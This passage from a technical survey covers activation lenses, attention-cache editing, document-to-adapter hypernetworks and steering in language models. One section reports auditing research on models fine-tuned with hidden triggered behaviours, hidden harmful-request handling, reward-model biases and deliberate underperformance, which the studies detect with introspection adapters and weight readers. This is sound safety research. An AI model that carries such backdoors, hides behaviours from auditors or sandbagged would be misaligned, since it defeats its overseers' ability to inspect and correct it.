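- In the brain, information enters the workspace in an all-or-nothing way and competes with other information for entry. They consider this not yet fully demonstrated for the J-space. The experiment with mixed country names, which Gurnee and colleagues added after an early draft of the commentary, supports an abrupt transition.
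- The theory predicts dedicated neurons for the workspace, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that hold everything else.
- The brain can keep information active by sending it round in loops. A forward pass goes through the layers only once, although the model can read its own output in later passes.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in the same commentary, question whether the model has a workspace in the full sense. In the original theory, the workspace sends information to every specialised process. Gurnee and colleagues showed that J-space content influences many later computations, but they did not identify separate processes that all receive it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has conscious experience, and their experiments do not settle it.

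Nanda and two collaborators repeated several of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, using a lens built from only 25 passages. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words, and found a weak effect when they swapped items that the model had to name. They could not reproduce the results for poetry or arithmetic, perhaps because of mistakes in their setup or because the model is less capable.

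Their result for two-step questions weakens the case for intermediate steps in that model. Swapping the intermediate result changed the answer, but swapping the answer directly worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capitals, then swapping France also changes Paris, without any second step. The difference in timing is evidence against this explanation for Sonnet 4.5, but the swap alone could not have ruled it out.

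Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the lens often showed these on ambiguous sentences. Steering away from them made the model less likely to recognise a pun such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". The result is preliminary, with only two prompts for each kind of ambiguity. Removing the tokens' vectors instead of steering against them had little effect.

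Reading also works on smaller models. *J-Space* tested Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. It warns that swaps easily push the smaller models too far, so users may need to apply them in fewer layers.

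## Writing text into the attention cache

Swapping concepts redirects a computation the model is already doing, but it doesn't add new information, such as that Sandra moved to the garden. A single added vector can hold a sentence like that, but so far models repeat the sentence better than they use it. The attention cache has more room. In Qwen3-4B, a token's residual-stream vector has 2,560 numbers, while its stored keys and values contain 73,728, according to Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*. A sentence adds a set of keys and values for every token. The model also needs no extra training to use them, because it already reads from the cache when it processes each token.

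### What an added entry does

Take one attention head at one layer. From the existing entries it computes an output o, and Z is the sum of their weights before the head rescales them to add up to 1. If we add an entry with key k* and value v*, a later token with query q gets

o′ = (1 − p)·o + p·v*, where p = exp(s*) / (Z + exp(s*)) and s* = q·k*/√d

The head's new result combines a share 1 − p of its old result with a share p of the new value. Suppose Z is 100. If the user asks where Sandra is, the query might match the new key well enough for exp(s*) to be 25, and the new value then makes up a fifth of the result. If the next question is about tax, exp(s*) might be 0.1, and the share drops to a thousandth, whereas an ordinary steering vector has the same strength for both questions.

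The formula also applies to a block of many entries. The block's own attention output replaces v*, and the sum of its unscaled weights, which Zweiger and colleagues call its attention mass, replaces exp(s*).

### Loading facts before the question

In *Knowledge Packs*, Andrey Pustovit runs a set of facts through the model, saves the keys and values, and later loads them as the beginning of the cache. The model then processes the user's question as usual.

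Writing facts into the attention cache is equivalent to putting them at the start of the prompt. Later tokens cannot change earlier cache entries, so the saved entries are the same as those an ordinary prompt would have produced, and a model that always picks the most probable token will write the same answer. Pustovit checked this on 700 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which many questions require combining two passages. For both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods gave the same answers, character for character, in all 700 cases.

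The equivalence holds only if the saved text has the same format as the prompt. Chat models learn to expect special marker tokens around system instructions and user messages. When Pustovit computed the cache from text without these markers, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.2% on Qwen and from 61.5% to 56.0% on Llama. The loss was larger on questions that link two passages. Formatting the facts and the question separately can also insert a marker twice, which lowered Llama's accuracy by another 1.5 points. Pustovit suspects that differences like these explain earlier reports that a loaded cache works better than a prompt.

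The method avoids repeated processing. After five searches for relevant passages, an ordinary prompt had 739 tokens, while with a loaded cache the model had to process only the question's 35. But the loaded entries take up as much memory as a prompt's entries, and every new token still attends to them. For a collection of 5,000 facts, Pustovit stored the text instead of the cache and recomputed the cache for the relevant facts when a question arrived, which took about 5 milliseconds.

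### Reminders at a few layers

Liu and colleagues make the extra cache entries for Memory Inception by placing a written reminder in a short template, such as "Internal response style:", and running it through the model. At each chosen layer, the model's own matrices turn the hidden states of the reminder's tokens into keys and values, which the software keeps in a separate bank. The template affects these entries, but the software doesn't store any for the template's tokens.

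To choose where to attach the bank, they run calibration prompts and score each attention head by how much better its queries match the reminder than a text with the opposite meaning:

a = maxⱼ (q·k⁺ⱼ/√d) − maxⱼ (q·k⁻ⱼ/√d)

Here k⁺ are the keys of the reminder and k⁻ are those of the opposite text. The software keeps the highest-scoring heads in each layer, ranks the layers by the sum of those heads' scores, and keeps the top layers. One layer was enough to make a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model more agreeable, but making it neurotic, which goes against its usual manner, took at least ten. Liu and colleagues did not compare the chosen layers with the same number of other layers, so it is unclear how much the selection helps. The calibration prompts also came from the same pool as the test questions and may overlap with them.

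Ordinary attention adds up the weights in each block, so a long conversation tends to outweigh a short reminder. Memory Inception compares the average weights instead and adds an adjustable boost for the reminder. This keeps the reminder's influence from shrinking just because the conversation grows, but it also makes the method not equivalent to a prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested two uses. In the first, the reminder described a personality trait, and the model then rated itself on a 50-item questionnaire. The score was the change in the intended trait, on a scale of 1 to 5, minus the average change in the other four traits. In the second, the bank held general problem-solving advice that GPT-5.5 had extracted from a few worked examples.

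| Test | Model | No guidance | Prompt | Steering vector | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Llama, 8B | 0 | 0.645 | 0.185 | 0.775 |
| Personality | Qwen, 30B | 0 | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.270 |
| University physics | Qwen, 30B | 73.9% | 75.4% | – | 76.9% |
| Applied mathematics | Qwen, 30B | 61.0% | 67.3% | – | 63.8% |

The bank clearly beats the steering vector on personality, but neither the bank nor the prompt is consistently better. On a third model, gpt-oss-120b, the prompt did better on personality. The bank's clearest advantage is its smaller size. In the Qwen model, one entry takes 10 kibibytes across the five chosen layers, while a prompt token takes 96 kibibytes because it has to be stored in all 48 layers.

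### One entry near the last layer

*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) adds a single entry to the attention cache, at layer 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. It stores facts outside the model, in a table with rows such as "Mark, profession, doctor". Small trained networks and ordinary program code extract the facts from the conversation and look up the answer to a question, so the cache entry only has to make the model output that answer.

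Finding a suitable value took several attempts. The model ignored averaged word embeddings, and a network trained to produce values worked for all 68 facts in its training set but for none of 8 new ones. Wind then used the output matrix's row for the answer token t, much as Sakarvadia and colleagues did when they injected missing facts:

v* = α‖h‖ · Wₜ/‖Wₜ‖

The rescaling matters because hidden states at this depth have a length of about 700, while the rows have a length of about 1. A value made this way needs no training and worked for 7 of the 8 new facts, but the key comes from a small trained network.

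Wind makes the entry available only while the model computes the first token of its answer, so the model writes "Mark" once and continues normally. When the entry stayed available for longer, the model wrote "Mark Mark Mark" and did not stop. This is probably because the value pushes towards "Mark" just as hard after the model has written the word as before, and only one layer remains that could counteract it.

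The method therefore supplies a word rather than a fact that the model can reason with. The program code solves two-step questions, such as what the user's husband does for a living, before anything reaches the cache. The method does not support answers longer than one token, such as "New York". The whole system retrieved the right answer for 94.4% of 54 simple inputs but only 57.6% of all 132 inputs, mostly because it misclassified relationships when it extracted the facts.

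### Shifting entries that are already there

Cache steering, introduced by Belitsky and colleagues, shifts stored keys and values once and adds no entries to the cache. They built the shift for the last prompt token by comparing prompts whose worked examples included step-by-step reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only the answer. They then appended a neutral token, such as a line break, to the user's prompt so that the model reads the shifted entry before it generates any text.

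Across six models with up to 8 billion parameters and four reasoning tests, cache steering scored higher than a steering vector in 19 of the 24 model-test combinations, and higher than adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt in 13. It also made answers much longer, for example 285 tokens instead of 160 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Generation took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as without steering, while repeated activation steering took about 15.

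The style of the examples carried over to the model's answers. A 360-million-parameter model used a "Step 1, Step 2" format in 95% of its answers when the examples did, but only 15% of its answers followed a rarer format with labelled premises. Like a steering vector, the shift selects among things the model can already do.

Shifting keys is riskier than shifting values because keys also encode position. Most current models use *rotary position embedding*, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between them:

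(Rₜq)·(Rⱼk) = q·(Rⱼ₋ₜk)

Rₜ is the rotation for position t, so adding keys from different positions mixes different rotations. When Pustovit did this at full strength, only 27% of outputs were coherent. Belitsky and colleagues got their best results with the key shift scaled by 0.3 and the value shift scaled by 6.

Pustovit combined a value shift with loaded facts. At shift strengths up to 0.7, the model answered as many questions correctly as with the facts alone, and its answers became somewhat more formal. At a strength of 2, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 40.5%.

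### Compressing a long document

A full cache takes up a lot of memory for long texts. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) report that 128,000 tokens take up 84 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They replace the document's cache with a much smaller one and train the smaller cache's keys and values directly, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

Training the small cache to reproduce the document worked perfectly for recitation but poorly for other questions, much like the vectors that Tarasov and colleagues found by search. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore have the model read one chunk c of the document at a time and write a question and answer x about it. They then train the small cache C to give the same next-token probabilities as the chunk itself:

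minimise over C: Σ D( P(· | c, x₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ P(· | C, x₍<ᵢ₎) )

The sum runs over all tokens i of the generated conversations, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Starting the cache from the document's first tokens instead of random numbers raised accuracy on questions about patient records from 29.9% to 55.3%.

In the original tests, the trained caches performed as well as the full document and used 38.6 times less memory on average. A model limited to 128,000 tokens could use a cache made from a 484,000-token textbook. Training took about 30 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the method is worthwhile only when users ask many questions about the same text. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections of documents.

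Zweiger and colleagues avoid this training. They keep a small subset of the original keys and solve for new values that reproduce the attention output of the full cache. They also have to preserve the attention mass (the sum of the keys' weights before normalization), or the document would lose influence relative to the text that follows. For a query of all zeros, for example, every key has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so 50 keys cannot match the mass of 5,000. To correct this, they give each kept key a bias βⱼ, which multiplies its weight by exp(βⱼ) so that one key can have the weight of many. They compute both the biases and the values with standard least-squares calculations. For a 60,000-token document, the fitting took about 4 seconds, while choosing the keys and collecting sample queries took from about ten seconds to over ten minutes, depending on the version of the method.

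The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores on questions about scientific papers. The model scores 0.104 without the paper and 0.444 with the full cache. The KVzip method keeps selected original cache entries unchanged.

| Share of the cache kept | Attention Matching | KVzip | Text summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.338 | 0.127 | – |
| 5% | 0.416 | 0.220 | 0.219 |
| 10% | 0.428 | 0.411 | 0.283 |

*Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It fits attention first, then trains all the entries on the model's own responses to 480 generic prompts about the document. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a cache compressed 32-fold, the method scored 96.7% on RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval tasks, compared with 40.0% for an improved version of KVzip. Arbitrary details are harder to keep. When the document was a phone book, the method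 found 70–88% of numbers at 16-fold compression, but at 64-fold compression it and all the methods it was compared with found almost none.

Trained caches can also worsen answers to unrelated questions. In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) asked general-knowledge questions while an unrelated document's cache was loaded. The trained caches lowered accuracy more than the full document did, and the model more often invented quotations from the document or attributed the answer to it. An added entry should have little effect when a query doesn't match its key, but training only on questions about the document never penalizes keys for matching unrelated queries. Taking 5% of the training data from unrelated conversations reduced the problem considerably, as did a filter that removes the cache when a question seems unrelated. The filter made the right choice more than 90% of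 the time.

### Inserting text after the conversation has begun

A cache loaded at the start can be exact because nothing comes before it. Inserting a precomputed block after the model has begun to generate creates three difficulties.

New keys need positions, and those at the start of the conversation are already taken. Software can rotate the new keys to any position. It can also keep the numbering as if a compressed document still had its original length, as Zweiger and colleagues and Chen and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues store a reminder's keys without rotation and compare them with unrotated queries, so the reminder always appears to be at distance zero. This keeps attention to the reminder from weakening with distance, but it also removes the order of its tokens from the attention scores.

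**Missing context.** A block computed separately has never attended to the conversation. If the inserted text reads "She has moved to the garden", its entries cannot reflect that "she" is Sandra. Zweiger and colleagues processed the chunks of a document separately, then rotated the keys to the right positions. The result was less faithful than when the model had read the whole document first, even if the chunks had unrelated content. Pustovit found a loss of 6 points after joining two separately built caches that both started at position zero. Computing the second with the first already in place removed the loss, but this corrects both the positions and the missing context, so we can't tell which mattered. Separate blocks can still be useful. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined caches trained on two companies' annual reports, and the model predicted answers that required both reports much better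 than with either cache alone.

If the model has already written that Sandra is in the kitchen, adding a new fact to the cache doesn't remove the entries for that sentence or anything the model computed from them. Later tokens can attend to both the old claim and the new fact. An ordinary message at the end of the conversation has the same limitation, although the model does process that message in light of the earlier text. Recomputing the conversation with the new fact at the start would update the old entries, but not the words already written.

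Most of the experiments avoid these difficulties by changing the cache early:

| Method | What it conveys | When the change was made |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Packs | Facts | Before the question |
| Compressed caches | A document | Before the question |
| Cache steering | A style of reasoning | After the prompt, before the first generated token |
| Prometheus Mind | One word | At the first generated token |
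| Memory Inception | Advice or a manner | Before the conversation, and for manner also between turns |

None of these tests inserts a new fact while the model is answering. Zweiger and colleagues repeatedly compressed the cache while a model worked on competition mathematics, and a preliminary result suggests that the model could still reason well. But compression shortens what the model has already processed instead of adding to it.

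The test of updating the reminder between turns used 204 conversations of 8, 16 or 24 turns. At turn 5, 9 or 13, the user asked the model to change its manner, for example from dismissive to anxious, and the software updated the reminder to match. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the later replies showed each manner, and the score was the rating for the new manner minus the rating for the old one. On Qwen, Memory Inception scored 0.82, a steering vector 0.53 and a prompt fixed at the start 0.44. On Llama, the steering vector did slightly better than Memory Inception.

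Although Memory Inception improved on the fixed prompt on Qwen, reply quality fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 7.8. Quality was lowest for the change from dismissive to anxious in the longest conversations, where replies averaged 4.0. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the prompt when the user asked for the change, which is the fairer comparison. The new prompt produced a larger shift than Memory Inception in 12 of 18 combinations of manner and conversation length, and better-rated replies in all 18.

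## Turning text into weight changes and back

Facts stored in the weights take up no room in the attention cache. Ordinary training can put them there, but it needs a data set and many optimisation steps for each new text. A hypernetwork, like those that produce steering vectors, can learn to output the weight change directly.

### From a description or a document to an adapter

In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI built a hypernetwork that reads a task description and outputs the two matrices of a LoRA adapter for each layer the adapter changes. They trained it either to reproduce existing adapters or to reduce the model's errors on the task when the generated adapter is loaded.

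Charakorn and colleagues report that after the hypernetwork learned to reproduce nine existing adapters, its versions matched the originals' test scores. When they trained it on the tasks themselves, including more tasks improved its results on tasks it had never seen. According to Sakana AI, generating an adapter takes less than a second.

A task description mostly tells the model which of its skills to use. To store facts, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built a second hypernetwork, with 309 million parameters, that takes a whole document:

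1. The unmodified model reads the document, and the software records every token's activation at every layer.
2. For each layer, the hypernetwork uses eight trained queries to attend to these activations. Each query produces one row of A and one column of B, so the adapter has the same size however long the document is.
3. The software adds the product BA, multiplied by a trained constant, to the last matrix of that layer's MLP.

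During training, the adapted model has to answer questions without the document as the original model answers them with it. If c is the document, x a question, y an answer and H(c) the generated adapter, the hypernetwork minimises

D( P(y | x, c; θ) ‖ P(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

averaged over many documents, where θ stands for the original weights. The compressed caches of Eyuboglu and colleagues have almost the same objective, but each of those caches needs its own training run. Here the training happens once, and a new document needs only a forward pass.

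The software splits a long document into chunks and stacks the chunks' matrices, which amounts to adding up their weight changes:

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

The hypernetwork processes each chunk separately, so it may miss references from one chunk to another, as separately built caches do.

On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the generated adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic with facts from a passage, it reached about 66%. The next table shows results on questions that combine several facts from longer documents. The comparison method, context distillation, trains a separate adapter for each document by gradient descent.

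| Method | Score, relative to the prompt | Time per document | Extra memory for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 85.7% | 0.21 s | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, layer by layer | 84.4% | 0.55 s | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation, 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 s | 7.8 GB |

Putting the text in the prompt still gives more accurate answers, so an adapter makes most sense for a long text that users ask about repeatedly. With a 128,000-token text in the prompt, the model needed over 12 GB of extra memory to answer, compared with under 50 MB with the adapter. A version trained to remember a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text did so almost perfectly up to 40,000 tokens, five times the model's normal limit, although that test requires remembering only one fact.

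Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that the hypernetwork may also have learned to treat every question as being about the document. Trained caches have a similar problem.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies the approach to a model with 284 billion parameters. With the generated adapter and no document in the prompt, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The test supplied the correct preceding text for each token. Tarasov and colleagues found this way of testing too lenient for compressed vectors.

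### A prompt as a change to the weights

Calculating a weight change from a prompt doesn't always require a hypernetwork. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a block of attention and MLP can give the same output without the prompt if its MLP weights are changed slightly.

Suppose that for one token, the MLP's first matrix W receives a vector a without the prompt and a + d with it. To get the same result without the prompt, we need a change ΔW for which (W + ΔW)a = W(a + d). One solution is

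ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because aᵀa = ‖a‖², which makes ΔW·a equal to Wd.

For example, let W have rows (1, 3) and (0, 2), let a = (2, 0), and let the prompt add d = (0, 1). With the prompt, the output is W(2, 1) = (5, 2). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (1.5, 0) and (1, 0). The changed matrix has rows (2.5, 3) and (1, 2), and multiplying it by a gives (5, 2) again. ΔW has rank one because both of its rows are nonzero multiples of a.

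In a real model, d also travels past the MLP in the residual stream, so an exact match requires adding d to the MLP's output as well. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the proof to every token position, later layers and blocks with layer normalisation.

The existence of ΔW does not show that a prompt works like training, because for any single non-zero vector a and any output we choose, some rank-one change produces that output. The change is also specific to the token. If another token has a = (0, 2), the ΔW above has no effect on it, although the prompt might. We also have to run the model with the prompt first, because we need d to calculate ΔW.

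*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) looks for one change that works for all tokens. The method runs example answers through the model with and without the instruction, and records aᵢ and dᵢ for every token i at every layer. It then calculates two things for each layer:

- The *thought vector* is the average of the dᵢ, which the software adds as a constant.
- The *thought matrix* is the M that minimises Σᵢ ‖M·aᵢ − W·dᵢ‖² + ρ‖M‖², where ρ penalises large changes. The software adds M to W.

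The thought vector is a steering vector made by averaging differences. The theory supports averaging because the mean is the constant vector with the smallest total squared error. But a constant vector cannot reflect how the prompt's effect varies from token to token. The thought matrix recovers only the part of that variation that is linear in a.

How much this loses depends on the task. These are accuracies for Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters:

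| Task | With the instruction | With the weight change only |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply or add numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Capital to country | 80.0% | 67.2% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| First item of a list | 83.3% | 31.7% |

The weight change could also store new facts. For a dictionary of 32 invented pairs, the model gave the right entry 91% of the time. Accuracy fell when the wording of the question differed from the examples, so the change was partly fitted to their phrasing.

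### Training a model to describe its own weight change

Reading a weight change is useful when someone has fine-tuned a model and we want to know what it learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a single LoRA adapter that makes any fine-tuned copy of a given model describe its own fine-tuning. To get training data with known answers, they choose the answer first and then fine-tune a copy to fit it. If Mᵢ is such a copy, q a question and yᵢ the right answer, the adapter A minimises

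−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ ⊕ A)

where ⊕ means loading the adapter on top of the copy. Only A changes during this training.

In the main test, each of 4,760 copies brought up a hidden topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. The adapter learned from 4,660 copies and then named the topics of the other 100 without seeing the codes. A judge rated its answers from 1 to 5, and they averaged 4.76 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another model that guessed the topic from each copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

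These scores cannot come from text inversion, because the question is the same for every copy and contains nothing about the topic. The adapter also worked when an invisible character, rather than a code, triggered the behaviour. It worked to some extent on copies with fully retrained weights.

It failed at two other tasks. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising news that a copy had learned, hardly better than no adapter. Adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to report the secret code got none of 100 right on any of five models. The researchers suspect that naming a trigger is harder than naming a behaviour, much as working out a program's password is harder than seeing what the program does after accepting it.

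More varied training helps with the first problem. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter using nearly 600 copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with behaviours from six categories. They added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have learned to hide a worrying behaviour and deny it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of cases with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals.

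Nine other models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. The adapter's reports revealed this for seven of them but never mentioned the codes.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on an open copy of the model with 52 supposed reward-model biases. The model reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported the aim behind them. On the original model, by contrast, NLAs helped auditors find that aim but did not help them find significantly more of the individual biases. The two tools may therefore complement each other, though nobody has compared them on the same model.

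False reports are a problem here too. The adapter produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from two models that were underperforming deliberately, and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that were not.

### Reading the numbers directly

Goel and colleagues leave open whether an adapter that runs inside the fine-tuned model is reading the model's weights or its activations. *LoRAcles* avoids this question by giving the weight change as input to a separate language model, the reader, so the fine-tuned model doesn't have to run. *LoRAcle*, a model card for one such reader, describes how software compresses the weight change into a set of directions and adds them to the reader's residual stream.

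Readers of this kind must deal with the fact that many pairs of matrices describe the same weight change. For any invertible matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

so a reader that looks at B and A separately could learn accidents of how someone trained the adapter. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, solve this by converting every change to one standard form before reading it.

*LoRAcles* trained its readers on up to 100,000 adapters, each fine-tuned on a few documents and paired with questions about them. The readers beat earlier methods on AuditBench and were the first to have some success at describing triggers that depend on a message's meaning. But they also invent details and usually report only the most obvious change.

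General-purpose models can do some of this without special training. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated an experiment that Takehi and colleagues had done with GPT-6 Astra, giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks as printed numbers. Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks. But for three networks trained on Python, English and Japanese in Latin letters, it answered "English" every time. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likewise concludes that such answers come largely from the expectations of the model reading the weights.

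Claude was better at writing weights than at reading them. With one edit, it raised a failing controller's success rate on a simple driving task from 0% to 100%. By testing changes to an 800-million-parameter Qwen model on practice problems, it raised the model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. These edits made the model less likely to get stuck in loops, which let it use ability it already had.

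### Comparing two models through their activations

We can also study a weight change through its effect on the hidden state. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the same prompt through a fine-tuned model and its original, subtracted one activation from the other at the same token, and gave the difference to the original model's NLA verbalizer:

Δ(x) = h(x; fine-tuned) − h(x; original)

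They used Taboo models and prompts unrelated to the secret words. For most of these models, at least one description named the word. The best tokens to examine were usually those before the user's message, such as the ones that mark the start of the system prompt. Activations there don't depend on what the user writes, so an auditor could find the word before the model has generated anything.

The descriptions were less helpful for three models trained to give bad advice. An AI agent used them to work out what each model had learned, and a grader scored its conclusions from 1 to 5:

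| Tool | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Five questions to each model, no internal access | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens combines the logit lens, Patchscopes and steering, and needs no training. Because of its training, the NLA usually began its descriptions with a text's genre and format. The agent mistook these recurring labels for the main finding and missed the bad advice.

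An NLA's training data contains no differences between models, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained NLAs further on such differences, with a bonus for naming the secret word. On seven words left out of this training, the NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%. It rarely named the other models' words, so it had not simply learned to guess more nouns. For a Gemma model, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

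The method also needs the two models to be similar. When the fine-tuned model had trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, the original model's NLA was no longer usable.

### From text to weights and back to text

In another test, Goel and colleagues went from text to weights and back. They wrote a headline, had a model expand it into 100 news stories that never state it outright, and fine-tuned a copy on those stories. Their adapter then got the copy to report the headline, with average ratings of 4.22 and 4.56 out of 5 on two models. This method would not allow live editing, because the step from text to weights was ordinary training.

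Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026), in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, used Doc-to-LoRA to turn recipes for cacio e pepe and Japanese udon noodles into adapters. They loaded the adapters one at a time and asked the model for the recipe, which it reproduced with minor paraphrasing. They then mixed the two recipes halfway, using the vectors from which the hypernetwork calculates the adapters. With this mix, the model described udon in a creamy Parmesan sauce, although the original recipe used Pecorino and neither recipe contained cream. These results are single examples.

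In a larger test, the model had to name the field of a group of physics papers from the average of their vectors. Judges accepted 73.3% of its answers when the papers shared a field and none when they came from unrelated fields.

In these tests, the adapted model uses the weight change to answer questions but does not describe the change itself. If an adapter also made the model more agreeable, asking for the recipe would not reveal that. No known study has used a trained reader of weight changes to describe a hypernetwork's adapter, then edited the description and turned it into another adapter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did the equivalent with activations.

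### Changing the weights in the middle of an answer

Developers already replace a model's weights while it is writing, but they do it to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training then updates its weights. Waiting for the longest answers to finish leaves processors idle, so *PipelineRL* (2025) installs the new weights mid-answer and keeps the existing attention cache. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this made generation up to four times faster without hurting accuracy. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same practice, with a brief pause for each update.

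These updates come from ordinary training and are small. *vSFT* (2026) comes closer to writing text into a running model's weights. It uses a hypernetwork to update an AI agent's weights repeatedly during a task, in response to a supervisor's written feedback.

Keeping the cache creates a mismatch. If the weights change after 1,000 tokens, the next token's query comes from the new weights, but the 1,000 cached keys and values come from the old ones. Neither version of the model would produce this combination. The mismatch occurs even if the matrices that compute keys and values don't change. A Doc-to-LoRA adapter, for example, changes only the MLPs, but this changes the residual stream and therefore the keys and values that the adapted model would compute in every later layer.

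The harm depends on how far the weights have moved. *PipelineRL* found that the old cache changed the model's predictions only slightly more than a recomputed one did. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), predictions from old and recomputed caches for a 32,000-token text diverged by only 0.0007 after ten updates. Huang and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.03 to 0.04 in their ordinary tests of adapter updates, but 0.49 after 100 updates.

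An old cache can also cancel most of what the model has learned. In *CacheReforge* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 53.8% to 58.8% after 32 adapter updates when the software recomputed the cache, but only to 54.8% with the old cache. Changes to the matrices that compute values did the most damage. This is consistent with Loos and Eberle's finding that an adapter's trained behavior largely disappears when the model works from a cache computed without the adapter.

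An adapter made from a document is meant to change the model's answers substantially in one step, so the tolerance seen in reinforcement learning may not apply to it. Charakorn and colleagues load theirs before the question, which avoids a mismatch between the cache and the new weights. Recomputing the cache is the safe way to load an adapter mid-conversation. For a long conversation, Huang and colleagues' timings suggest that this can take longer than Doc-to-LoRA takes to generate the adapter.

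## Keeping repeated reading and writing coherent

A program that controls a model's hidden state throughout an answer has to repeat one cycle many times. Suppose it is meant to keep a customer-support assistant polite:

1. A reader describes the activation at the end of a paragraph, perhaps as "about to blame the customer".
2. The program compares the description with what it wants and chooses an edit, or none.
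3. It adds a vector to the residual stream.
4. The model writes the next paragraph, attending to the edited token.
5. The reader describes the new activation.

Errors in reading or editing carry over into later cycles. If the first description is a confabulation, the edit based on it changes the text needlessly, and the next description may correctly report a conversation that the mistake helped create. If each reading independently has a 2% chance of triggering a needless edit, an answer with 50 readings has a 64% chance of containing at least one. An edit can also be too weak or too strong, and its traces in the attention cache remain through every later cycle.

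### How strong an edit can be

A weak edit has no visible effect. The edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" needed an injection strength of 0.5 to remove the old rhyme, and at that strength some of the new lines were already garbled, so the usable range can be narrow.

Its upper end is the *comprehension threshold*, the largest strength at which the model can still do simple arithmetic. To find it, an experimenter adds the vector to the user's message while the model answers sums whose results are single tokens. If the model gets most of them right, the experimenter tries a higher strength, and otherwise a lower one, halving the remaining interval each time. Every combination of model, layer and concept needs its own search. Stating strengths as fractions of the threshold makes them easier to compare between models.

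The threshold is an upper limit, and strengths below it can still be unsafe. Most tasks are harder than a sum, and a one-token answer gives repeated edits no time to build up. Damage can also start well below the point of collapse. When Vitenko halved the strength from 1 to 0.5 on 400 MATH problems, the loss of accuracy shrank from 3.1 to 1.6 percentage points, while the tokens saved fell only from 32.2% to 29.8%. At a strength of 2, the largest model reached the token limit in 39% of its answers.

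Coherence also depends on how many layers and tokens the software adds the vector to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 at every layer with an evaluation-awareness vector, and found that a strength of 0.1 times the middle layer's average activation length generally kept the output coherent. A strength is hard to interpret without knowing which layers and tokens it applies to.

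### What steering costs

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 steering methods on two Gemma models under the same conditions. It uses AxBench's three ratings (presence of the requested concept, relevance to the user's request, and fluency) and combines them as AxBench does. The table shows changes from the unsteered 9-billion-parameter model, with each method at the strength that gave its best combined score.

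| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Combined score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
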